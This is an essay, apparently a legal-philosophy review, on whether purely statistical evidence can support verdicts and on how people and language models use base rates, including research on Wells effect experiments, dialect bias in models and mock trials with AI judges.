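Chiao (2023) clearly states this worry in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, although he doesn't share it. He describes a "Powerful Intuition" that showing something to be true of "many people just like you" is very different from showing it to be true of you. He thinks this intuition explains why people would be uneasy about replacing judges with software even if the software were fair, transparent and easy to understand.

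The intuition applies to language models as well as to older statistical tools. A model completes "The first person to walk on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often come next in the text it learned from. In Chiao's view, the answer therefore lacks the right causal connection with the fact that makes it true. But people wrote "Neil Armstrong" in those texts because he did walk on the moon, so the landing is among the causes of the model's answer. The concern is greater in a new lawsuit over an accident, because no training text describes the accident and only the case file can connect the model's answer with it.

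Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, a risk assessment tool weighs an arrested man's age, sex and alleged crime, and the judge follows its recommendation to detain him. In the other, a judge without a tool considers the same facts together with the man's demeanour, record, unstable employment and drug use, and also detains him. The second judge relies on generalisations too, for example about how people without steady jobs behave on bail, although the decision may seem more individual. Researchers have tested the tool's generalisations against data, whereas the judge's come from one person's experience.

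Both hearings therefore rely on generalisations, but that doesn't make them equally good. The second judge considered more facts about the man and could have asked for others. Bail is also an easy case for statistics because, as Chiao notes, the question before the court is about a probability.

Chiao's main argument is about what it means for evidence to track the truth. Enoch and colleagues ask whether the court would still have convicted this defendant if he had been innocent. Chiao would look instead at how a method performs over many cases, using two measures from medical testing:

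sensitivity = guilty people the method identifies ÷ all guilty people

specificity = innocent people the method clears ÷ all innocent people

Sensitivity here is a rate, not the condition that Enoch and colleagues call by the same name. In the prison yard, the rule "anyone in the yard is guilty" identifies all 99 attackers but does not clear the one innocent person there, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. If the police had also suspected the 9,900 other people in town, the same rule would clear 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people, for a specificity of 0.9999 (Chiao gives 0.99, but his figures yield the higher number). Like the likelihood ratio, specificity depends on where the calculation starts. Chiao accepts that clearing people whom nobody really suspected does not count in a method's favor. By the time of the trial everyone agrees that the attackers were in the yard, so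 the relevant specificity is 0.

As with the blood match in the first section, a system's accuracy in tests is not the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. In Chiao's example, a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 10% of the population have the property, only a third of the test's positive results are correct, but if 30% have it, about 66% are. A judge who wanted to turn an AI system's test results into a probability of guilt would therefore need to know what proportion of defendants are guilty. Using that figure would mean counting other defendants' guilt against this one.

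Chiao also considers an argument from the rule of law. On this argument, a court is supposed to check in every case that the state has a legal power to punish, but a court that relies on what is usually true permits punishment because it would be lawful in most similar cases. Chiao replies that the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, which means comparing them on a limited number of features. He adds that an accurate speed camera could protect drivers from arbitrary fines just as well as a hearing before a judge would.

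Neither reply fully answers the objection. A court can use the principle of treating like cases alike to decide what should follow once it has established the facts, but not to determine whether this defendant did what the prosecution alleges. A speed camera measures the speed of one particular car, so its reading is individualized evidence. However, Chiao claims only that greater accuracy is always a reason in favour of a tool, and he accepts that other values may outweigh it.

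### A risk score and a DNA match

*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) examines two programs from American criminal cases and reaches opposite conclusions about them.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed a six-year prison sentence that a Wisconsin judge had given him after he admitted two charges. The judge relied partly on COMPAS, a program that had rated Loomis likely to reoffend by comparing his criminal record and interview answers with data about other people. Its owner keeps the method secret. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence. Justice Bradley accepted that the score did not predict "the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend", but upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about him.

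Schmidt and colleagues consider the score purely statistical and argue that such evidence can't justify a severe sentence, just as it can't justify a conviction. They rely on normic support, Smith's test of whether an error would need explaining. If a man with a high score never offends again, there is nothing to explain, because some people with high scores never reoffend. But suppose his mother testifies that he has been taking harder drugs for years and getting into more and more trouble with the police. If he then stayed out of trouble, that would need an explanation, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship.

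They also object on moral grounds. One objection, which they take from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen, is that longer sentences for people from high-risk groups burden those people for the sake of everyone else's safety. Another is that a score based on features nobody can change gives an offender no incentive to reform.

The contrast with the mother's testimony is not very convincing. COMPAS also uses facts about the man himself, including his record and what he says about his work and temper. If years of trouble with the police make a crime-free future surprising when his mother describes them, it is unclear why they wouldn't when they appear in a questionnaire. Schmidt and colleagues also describe the court's task in two ways. They first say that the court must decide how likely the offender is to commit another crime, and later that it needs evidence that he *will*. A group frequency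 fits the first description much better than the second. Their moral objections don't depend on this point, and neither does their practical objection that COMPAS is only about 65% accurate at predicting reoffending.

*People v. Chubbs* arose from the rape and murder of a young woman in her California home in 1977. In 2012 police arrested Martell Chubbs because his DNA profile, which was in a national database, matched a trace from the scene. Nothing else connected him with the crime. The company that first analysed the trace, Sorenson, put the chance that a random Black person would match at 1 in 10,000. A program called TrueAllele later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion (1.62 × 10¹⁸) times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues start from 800,000 possible culprits, their estimate of the number of Black men in California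 at the time:

posterior odds = 1.62 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 800,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹² to 1

That makes it more than 99.9999999999% probable that the DNA was his.

Smith thinks that even such a match lacks normic support, since a coincidence needs no special explanation. Schmidt and colleagues accept his definition but reject this result. They say the court can ask what best explains the match instead of arguing from a high probability to guilt. If Chubbs left the DNA, a single chain of events explains both the trace and the match. If he didn't, an unknown man who happened to share his profile left it, which would be an extreme coincidence. They argue that evidence always normically supports its best explanation, because any rival explanation requires further circumstances. The match would then be individualized evidence, even though it takes statistics to show how rare the profile is.

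This reasoning does not extend to the prison yard. If the other 99 men attacked the guard while the defendant stood in the corner, that would explain the footage just as well. Schmidt and colleagues also exclude weaker DNA matches. If there is a 5% chance that someone else was the source, they think coincidence explains the match as well as guilt does. Yet guilt, with its single chain of events, is still the simpler explanation, so the difference between strong and weak matches must come from the probability. They accept a threshold, which may be vague and vary with the context. This is awkward for an account based on normic support, which Smith proposed as an alternative to relying on probability.

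The case is also a weak example. With the same 800,000 possible culprits, Sorenson's figure gives odds of only 1 to 80, a probability of about 1%. Schmidt and colleagues point out the discrepancy but assume for their argument that TrueAllele was right. They describe Chubbs as convicted on the DNA evidence, but their reference list includes a news story headlined "Man pleads no contest to 1977 murder of teen mom". A defendant who pleads no contest accepts a conviction without a trial, so it seems no court had to decide whether the match was enough to convict him.

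A program can use statistics without its output being purely statistical. TrueAllele compares a suspect's DNA with a trace from the crime scene, and the trace links the result to this crime. COMPAS has no such link, because it compares an offender with other offenders.

### What a predicted outcome tells a judge

Some software predicts how a court will decide a case. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) describes one program that correctly predicted 70% of US Supreme Court decisions from data such as the date and the lower court involved. Other programs predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from the wording of case documents, with an accuracy of 75 to 80%. Suppose such a program predicts that Mrs Brown will win, and 80% of its predictions of that kind have been correct. That record alone may not justify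 concluding that a competent colleague would probably find for her.

Bex and Prakken reject that inference. The 80% describes all the cases in which the program made this prediction, and the judge knows much more about Mrs Brown's case than that it is one of them. They compare the judge to someone drawing a ball from an urn of 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. If you know nothing else, 80% is a reasonable probability for red. But if you learn that the person who filled the urn put the red balls in first and never stirred them, it would be irrational to still think the top ball has an 80% chance of being red. Similarly, a program might always be right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones. The judge has to think about the details of this case to find out which kind it is, and can then ignore the prediction.

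That last step goes too far, because new information usually gives a reason to adjust a frequency rather than discard it. A judge who is about to rule against Mrs Brown and learns that most colleagues would probably rule for her has some reason to reread the file. The urn example does show that the prediction can't replace reading the file.

Their other objection is harder to answer. A judge decides a case, whereas a legal prediction program predicts what a judge would decide, so correctly predicting a *wrong* decision counts as a success. If every judge followed the program's predictions, its accuracy would rise to 100% without the decisions getting any better. People sometimes defend legal prediction by pointing to programs that detect skin cancer better than doctors, but those programs answer the same question as the doctor, and a laboratory can check both answers by examining the cells.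 The lack of such a check in court is also a problem for Chiao's argument, which needs a measure of how often a system finds the truth. Court records show whom judges convicted, but seldom which of those people were innocent.

Bex and Prakken conclude that a judge should consider only the legal reasons a program offers, as with a textbook or a colleague's advice, and should ignore its prediction of the outcome, even if the program has a good record. Most of the programs they discuss could not offer such reasons. Language models can produce legal reasons for almost any result, which makes it more important to know what their answers depend on.

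### When a model reads the whole file

The objection to verdicts by prediction can be extended to decisions about loans, benefits and medical appointments. Suppose a clinic has too few eye specialists, so it uses a program to decide which diabetic patients will see one. The appointments should go to those who have a certain eye disease. According to this argument, the clinic needs good grounds to *believe* that a patient has the disease, just as we need good grounds to believe someone did wrong before we blame them. A prediction shows only how common the disease is among patients with similar scans. That doesn't justify a belief about this patient, just as long odds don't justify believing that a lottery ticket has lost. At most, the argument gives the clinic a reason not to rely on predictions alone, and a large enough gain in accuracy or speed could outweigh that reason.

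The mistake in the argument is to confuse how a person or program learned to read a piece of evidence with what that evidence is about. In the example, the scan is of the patient's own eye, and if he has the disease, it caused the marks that the program detects. A specialist also learned to recognise those marks by looking at other people's eyes, but nobody would call her diagnosis purely statistical.

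The same distinction applies to a language model that reads a case file. If Mrs Brown's file includes the passer-by's statement that the bus was blue, and the model would have answered differently if the passer-by had said "red", then its answer depends on the bus itself through that statement. If the file contains only the fleet share, the model's answer is no better than the fleet share, however sophisticated the model is. The result in *Loomis* therefore applies to a model that judges a defendant by his resemblance to other defendants. The result in *Chubbs* offers some support for a model that works out what a trace or a statement shows, although TrueAllele performs one well-defined calculation and a language model does not.

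A model's answer may depend on both kinds of information. The model might respond to the testimony but also to the defendant's name or address, and its written reasons might mention only the testimony. Human judges have the same weakness, but if many courts use the same model, they will all repeat its errors, and the same groups will suffer each time. Bolinger thinks this pattern makes mistakes based on group membership especially harmful.

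Another problem arises if the judge treats the model's answer as new evidence. Suppose the passer-by's statement makes it 80% probable that the bus was blue, and the model, given that statement, also produces a figure of 80%. A judge who counted the model's answer as independent evidence would arrive at 94%. But the model had no information that the judge lacked. Its answer may reveal a mistake in the judge's reasoning, and in that respect it is more like an argument than testimony.

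### Correlations and reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes an objection that would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. The paper describes a "syntax monster" that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain words tend to follow certain others, which explains the ruling but offers no justification for it. The monster's text will contain legal reasons, but they were not the basis of its decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI system that works by correlation has this defect.

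The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks it is enough if an AI judge can write persuasive reasons for its decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the law often leaves several outcomes open, and that one of them is right partly because a court reached it by weighing reasons.

The objection is weaker against fact-finding than against legal judgment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since nobody expects a forecast to have a moral or legal justification. Which company's bus hit Mrs Brown is also a question of fact, and correlations, such as the passer-by's record with colours, are proper grounds for answering it. But whether the evidence is *enough* for a verdict is a legal judgment, because a standard of proof is a rule about what courts should accept.

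But AI systems may be able to apply such a rule. One could say that the brain activity behind a human judge's decision contains no reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that people reason at a higher level than their neurons, whereas a program's statistical processing is already its highest level. But whether a program has a higher level is the point in dispute. If a model works through an argument in writing and the argument really determines its answer, one could describe the argument as a higher level too.

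### Proposed Rule 707

American evidence law has a gap in how it treats AI conclusions. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Rule 702 requires expert testimony in federal courts to be reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert.

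Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same requirements to such output. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others said that prosecutors and other parties were already offering AI evidence without experts.

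In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It redrafted the text to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side and, in all but exceptional cases, an expert. The committee planned to study the new draft at its next meeting, announced for 15 October in Boston (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

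Even if the rule took effect, it would govern only whether a court may hear a machine's output, not whether a verdict could rest on it. To meet the rule's main test, reliability, the party offering the output would have to show that the system used sufficient data and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case. A program that used the two companies' fleets and timetables to correctly calculate the probability that a blue bus hit Mrs Brown might pass, although its result would be purely statistical. The rule would also cover only evidence that a party offers at trial, so it would not apply to a memo that a judge's own AI system wrote about the case.

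## How do people and language models use base rates when judging individuals?

Mock jurors in experiments treat base rates much as courts do. They accept the rate as a probability, but few will base a verdict on it alone. Psychologists call this the Wells effect, after Gary Wells, who demonstrated it in 1992. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether language models do the same, so the evidence about models comes from research on related questions.

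### Mrs Prob's dog

In Wells's adaptation of the blue bus case, a bus swerves and kills Mrs Prob's dog while she is walking it along a county road. She is colour-blind, and only two companies, Blue Bus and Grey Bus, use the road. Some participants learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Others learned that an attendant at a nearby weigh station had logged a blue bus shortly before the accident, but his log got the colour wrong 20% of the time. All participants then estimated the probability that Blue Bus was responsible and decided whether it should pay.

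Both groups put the probability at 80% on average. Yet 67.1% of the participants who heard about the log found Blue Bus liable, compared with 8.2% of those who heard about the traffic. The verdict gap, meaning the difference between those two rates, was about 59 percentage points. Judges were reluctant too, as Friedman and Turri note in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*

These results contradict the probability threshold view as a description of how jurors decide, but not as a view of how they should decide. If jurors followed a threshold, those who thought Blue Bus was 80% likely to be responsible would find it liable regardless of the evidence behind that estimate. Some participants may have required more than a 50% probability, since a third of those who heard about the log found Blue Bus not liable, but a stricter threshold should have affected both groups about equally.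 To explain the gap between the groups, the threshold would have to depend on the kind of evidence, so probability alone would not determine the verdict.

In another pair of versions, an official examined tyre tracks from the accident. Some participants heard that the tracks matched 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of Grey Bus's. Others heard that the official believed a blue bus was responsible, based on a matching technique that was right 80% of the time. Both groups again put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%, but only the group that heard the official's belief tended to find Blue Bus liable.

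A court might treat the tracks differently from a traffic share. The tracks come from this accident and, unlike a traffic share, bear on what happened on the road. They are four times as probable if the bus was blue, which is the same likelihood ratio as the passer-by's testimony in the first section. Participants seem to have treated the tracks like a traffic share because the official expressed his result as a proportion of each fleet. The Wells effect therefore seems broader than the rule in the case law, and a model that copied jurors would reject some evidence that a court could accept.

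Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, repeated the tyre-track and weigh-station versions with 152 psychology students and analysed the answers of 92. When the figure was 80%, students gave a slightly higher probability with the tyre tracks than with the weigh-station log (77% versus 69%), but they found Blue Bus liable less often with the tracks, although these groups were too small for a reliable comparison. Across all versions, including some with a figure of 40%, students found Blue Bus liable 24% of the time with the tracks and 44% with the log.

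Tripp excluded 38 students for failing a multiple-choice question on the meaning of "preponderance of the evidence" just after reading the definition. Confusion about the civil standard may therefore account for some of the reluctance in other experiments, but it can't explain the gap among the students who passed.

### Why people hold back

Wells thought that jurors check whether the evidence would have to be wrong if the defendant was not responsible. Someone who decides that a grey bus killed the dog must conclude that the attendant's log was wrong, but can still believe that Blue Bus accounts for 80% of the traffic. This is close to Smith's idea of normic support, on which a false log entry needs an explanation, but a grey bus killing the dog despite Blue Bus's larger share of traffic does not.

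Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated the effect but rejected this explanation. In one version, the official who believed that a blue bus was responsible admitted under cross-examination that it could have been a grey one. His belief would still be wrong if the bus was grey, so on Wells's account the admission should make no difference. But it led fewer participants to find Blue Bus liable, although it did not change the probability they gave. The researchers suggested that jurors hold back when they can easily imagine that somebody else did it. Participants' ratings of how easily they could imagine a grey bus accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts.

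Niedermeier and colleagues also considered whether people simply prefer to rely on another person's belief. According to Tripp's summary, they added a version in which a computer program concluded that Blue Bus was responsible, and participants accepted its conclusion as readily as a human witness's. If people respond to language models in the same way, an AI-written court memo stating that a blue bus hit Mrs Brown could persuade a reader who would have refused to rely on the fleet share it was based on.

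Sykes and Johnson (1999) tested another proposal, that verdicts depend on how surprised people would be to learn that the less probable company was responsible. Surprise helped to explain the verdicts when a witness had said he believed Blue Bus did it, but not when participants had only statistics, which is the most important case.

In 2012 Hal Arkes and two colleagues published five experiments on what changes people's probability estimates and what changes their verdicts. Adding a witness whom cross-examination had shown to be unreliable changed participants' verdicts but not their probability estimates. Jurors who followed the courts' rule should have ignored this witness, because his testimony contributed nothing. Evidence that Grey Bus was not responsible should have made Blue Bus more likely to be responsible, since they were the only two companies on the road. Instead, participants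 lowered their estimates that Blue Bus was responsible and found it liable less often.

Arkes and his colleagues also asked participants whether it is unfair to blame Blue Bus without proving that it hit the dog. The more strongly participants agreed, the more likely they were to find for the company. This pattern suggests a moral objection like those in the section on fairness, but people may adopt the principle to justify a verdict they have already reached.

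Many philosophers say statistics can't give knowledge, and Friedman and Turri tested whether ordinary people agree. In their first experiment, 138 participants read about a woman who correctly says either that a stranger's lottery ticket is a loser or that a striped animal is a zebra. Only 11% said she *knew* the ticket was a loser, while 78% said she knew the animal was a zebra when she saw it at a zoo. Most of those who read about the lottery still called her belief justified.

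The later experiments used more closely matched stories. In one, Bob concludes that his spider plant contains a certain chemical. When a test on the plant had shown this to be 99% likely, 68% of participants said he knew it, compared with 49% when a book gave the same figure for spider plants in general. A story about a beret produced a similar gap of 19 points, but one about an ancient bowl produced none. Turri's *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases* draws the same distinction between "outside" information about a population and "inside" information about a particular item.

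This supports the view that people distrust conclusions about an individual drawn from a population, and gives weaker support to the claim that lack of knowledge explains the Wells effect. Half the participants were willing to say that Bob knew something based on a general statistic, but hardly anyone in Wells's experiment would hold Blue Bus liable based on one. The comparison is rough, because Bob's figure was 99% and nobody was harmed if he was wrong.

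### Two language models and the surgeon

No published study appears to have given a language model Wells's cases, the blue bus, the prison yard or the gatecrasher. Researchers have used models as simulated jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), for example, tests how they respond to a defendant's statement. But these studies do not compare a base rate with individualized evidence of equal strength, so nobody yet knows whether models have a verdict gap or how large it might be.

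The most relevant experiments on base rates are about jobs. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran five experiments with 48 conditions and over 5,000 trials on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the results with data on people that Banaji and two colleagues published in 2019. Those people used statistics about men and women in their own estimates but thought badly of someone else who did so.

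The first experiment tested the models' own reasoning. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated how likely the man was to be the doctor, first without further information and then after being told that one of the two had performed surgery. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so that Vitali and Banaji could calculate what Bayes' theorem implied. They ran 420 sessions with each model.

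Before the models received the information about surgery, the median estimate that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude, so both used a base rate. Their later estimates, like people's, were close to what Bayes' theorem required. But in 99 to 100% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, while people allowed that some do. Question order also affected Claude's answers: it gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions when it had to estimate those shares first, compared with a median of 95% when it estimated them last.

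Three pilot studies looked at how the models judge somebody else. In the first, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says the man is more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average rating was 2.28 among 199 people, 1.81 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for Claude. Claude gave the lowest rating on all four items in 99.5% of its responses.

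The second pilot replaced the doctor with a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. People had been more lenient about these jobs, and their disapproval was not statistically significant for the construction worker. The models' ratings stayed well below neutral for all three. In the third pilot, the models had 30 cents of imaginary money and could give some to Person X. Claude typically gave 15 cents if Person X said the man and woman were equally likely to be a doctor, and nothing if Person X said the man was more likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases.

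The final experiment combined both tasks in one conversation, with 840 sessions per model. The model first estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot of an aircraft, given that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it rated Person X's statement about the doctor. The median ratings were 3 to 4 among people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Claude gave the lowest rating for fairness and justness every time, for accuracy 99.6% of the time and for intelligence 96.3% of the time. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemned another person for the same reasoning they had just used.

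That conclusion is too strong, because Person X is right only if some nurses perform surgery. Suppose surgery is ten times as common among doctors as among nurses, and that before hearing about it the odds of being a doctor are 3 to 1 for the man and 1 to 3 for the woman. Then

man: 10 × 3 = 30 to 1, or about 97%

woman: 10 × 1/3 = 10 to 3, or about 77%

The man is more likely to be a doctor unless no nurses perform surgery. In that case, both people are certainly doctors, and "equally likely" is the correct answer. In almost every trial of the first experiment, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery, and they answered "equally likely" in every trial of the first pilot. Given these answers, Person X was wrong, and a low accuracy rating was consistent.

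The same applies to the final experiment, where the models nearly always said that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control. If so, whoever spoke to it must be the pilot, and the base rate for men and women is irrelevant. The models clearly used sex in their initial estimates, but Person X was talking about two people already known to have performed surgery. Still, a mistake about how many nurses perform surgery hardly makes somebody unfair or unintelligent, so this doesn't fully explain why the models judged Person X so harshly. They had probably learned to treat any such claim about men and women as offensive.

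None of these experiments involved guilt or liability, and newer models have replaced both of those tested. The models' response also differs from the Wells effect. Wells's participants accepted that Blue Bus was 80% likely to be responsible but refused to make it pay, whereas Claude and GPT-4o rejected the probability statement itself. A court needs an assistant that can report an unwelcome probability accurately and still recognise that it is not proof. An assistant that calls the figure inaccurate or unfair may reach the right verdict, but it misinforms the judge about the evidence. There is also no reason to expect a model that objects to generalisations about women to object to one about a bus company.

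### A defendant's dialect

A defendant's way of speaking can reveal group membership even if nobody in the case mentions it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, asked language models for verdicts on defendants whose words were in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted more often when the words were in African American English. The verdicts should not have depended on dialect, because dialect is not evidence that someone committed a crime.

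Hofmann and colleagues found that this prejudice was largely hidden. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which described African Americans positively when the text named their race but still responded negatively to the dialect. A developer who tested those models only with explicit mentions of race would have missed the problem. This is an example of the danger described in the first section, that a model's background associations can affect how it reads a file even when the file contains no numbers.

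Those models are now old, but newer ones show similar associations. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone (average gap −0.77) and their writers as less educated (−0.69). The models also rated the texts as angrier, which is probably more relevant to a criminal case, but that gap averaged only 0.15 and was statistically significant in nine models.

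*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect often made models' dialect bias worse, whereas earlier work had found that explicit cues reduced it. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will correct for a stereotype when the file makes the speaker's group obvious.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found dialect bias in models from ten institutional and national settings. The models associated African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", and a postcolonial variety of Black English with "foreign". The study measured the probabilities that models assign to words. Neither it nor the study of 19 models tested verdicts, so they make it plausible, but don't establish, that current models would still convict more often because of dialect.

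The dialect results are also only indirect evidence about how models treat purely statistical proof. The 80% traffic share in Wells's experiment is accurate, and the question is how a juror may use it. A model that associates a dialect with being "shady" may not be relying on any real frequency. Better information could in principle correct a false stereotype, but it would not help with a model that has the correct frequency and wrongly treats it as proof.

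### Neglecting base rates and relying on them too much

Psychologists have usually worried about the opposite error, base rate neglect (the base rate fallacy from the first section). In a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of the taxis in a city are green and 15% are blue. A taxi causes an accident at night, and a witness who names the colour correctly 80% of the time says that it was blue. In 100 such accidents, she would correctly say "blue" in 12 of the 15 involving a blue taxi and wrongly say it in 17 of the 85 involving a green one. The probability that the taxi was blue is therefore 12/29, or 41%. Most people say about 80%, because they consider the witness's accuracy and ignore how few of the taxis are blue.

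The evidence on whether language models neglect base rates is mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi as showing that GPT-4 did so about as often as people do, although many of the models' errors in that study did not resemble human ones. It also cites evidence that models, like people, do better with natural frequencies, such as "12 of the 15", than with percentages. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) count base rate neglect among the better documented biases of language models. They also predict that models will adopt decision rules based on frequency, but say this has not been extensively tested. For a court, such a rule could be more troubling than base rate neglect, depending on how it uses a frequency such as a fleet share.

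The question labelled "base rate neglect" in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) is the Linda problem. Models read a description of a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model can answer correctly without using a base rate, so despite the question's label, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a fleet share.

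Other researchers check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that models at the time did not give coherent probabilities for claims whose truth was uncertain. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then compare that posterior with the one its prior and likelihoods imply. They cite research by Qiu and colleagues in which models departed from Bayes' theorem more than people did.

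The hospital problem is much easier, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the near-Bayesian answers about doctors and nurses. Once a model sets the probability that a nurse performs surgery to zero, it has almost nothing left to calculate. Atwell and colleagues used less clear-cut questions, such as how an unfinished conversation would end or whether an action was moral. They also found that models shifted their probabilities further towards an opinion when the user expressed it than when a third party did. If this carries over to case files, a judge who mentions which way she is leaning could get back a probability that partly reflects her own view.

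Most of these results come from models at least a year old, so they are a poor guide to how well the best current models calculate. A recent model will probably solve a textbook problem it recognises, like the one about the taxis. A case file is harder because nobody labels the base rate or points out that it matters.

The prosecutor's fallacy is a courtroom version of the same mistake. In the first section's blood-match example, a prosecutor would commit it by concluding from the 5% chance of a coincidental match that there is a 95% probability that the suspect left the stain. The defence attorney's fallacy is the opposite error of treating the match as worthless because 50,000 people in a city of a million would also match. The match actually multiplies the odds that the suspect left the stain by 20.

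Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, tested undergraduates for both errors. Students made more errors in the prosecution's favour when the match statistic was presented as the chance that an innocent person would match, and more in the defence's favour when it was presented as a percentage of the population. No published study appears to have tested language models for the prosecutor's fallacy, although a model that summarises forensic reports could easily introduce it by rewording one sentence.

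As the first section explained, neglecting a base rate makes the probability wrong, while treating it as proof is an error only in the verdict. The table compares how three imaginary systems handle two civil case files. The first file contains only Blue Bus's 80% fleet share. The second is a claim against the blue taxis' owner, with the same witness and numbers as above.

| System | Fleet share only | Taxis and witness |
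|---|---|---|
| Ignores base rates | 50%, not liable | 80%, liable |
| Calculates correctly and applies a 50% threshold | 80%, liable | 41%, not liable |
| Calculates correctly and also requires individualized evidence | 80%, not liable | 41%, not liable |

The system that ignores base rates reaches the verdict a court would reach in Mrs Brown's case, but only because it treats neither company as more likely to be responsible. If a developer corrected only its base rate neglect, it could become the threshold system, which would get the taxi case right but hold Blue Bus liable on its fleet share. A test that scored only probabilities would miss this problem, because the threshold system gives the same correct figures as the system that requires individualized evidence. The system that ignores base rates and the one that requires individualized evidence would also look the same if the test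 recorded only verdicts based on fleet share. Wells could detect the difference in people because he asked for both a probability and a verdict.

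## What have mock trials with language models found?

Researchers have had language models act as judges and jurors and recorded their verdicts. In two experiments, the models also estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty, and they usually acquitted people they rated as probably guilty. Wells's participants responded similarly in the Blue Bus case, but Wells also compared evidence about the company's share of traffic with an equally strong attendant's log. None of the experiments with models made such a comparison, so they show only indirectly how models treat purely statistical evidence.

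### Following the law on agreed facts

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case closely follows that of a Yugoslav general whom an international tribunal convicted of helping another army commit war crimes. The appeal depends on whether the law requires prosecutors to show that the defendant "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that did not require this proof, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others he publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The experiment's designers meant his attitude to be legally irrelevant.

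GPT-4o decided the case 100 times, 25 for each version. Precedent affected its decisions, but the defendant's attitude did not. The opposite was true of the judges. They differed most from GPT-4o when precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, and the judges upheld it 40% of the time. In a follow-up to the original experiment, law students had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran take this as a warning, since few people would prefer students to professional judges.

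In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, which 61 federal judges had also decided. A driver has injured his passenger, and a court has valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must choose which law applies. Wyoming courts must use the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

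In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer the designers considered correct. The judges gave it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, and GPT-4o scored 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it chose the law of the shared home state every time, even under Wyoming's rule.

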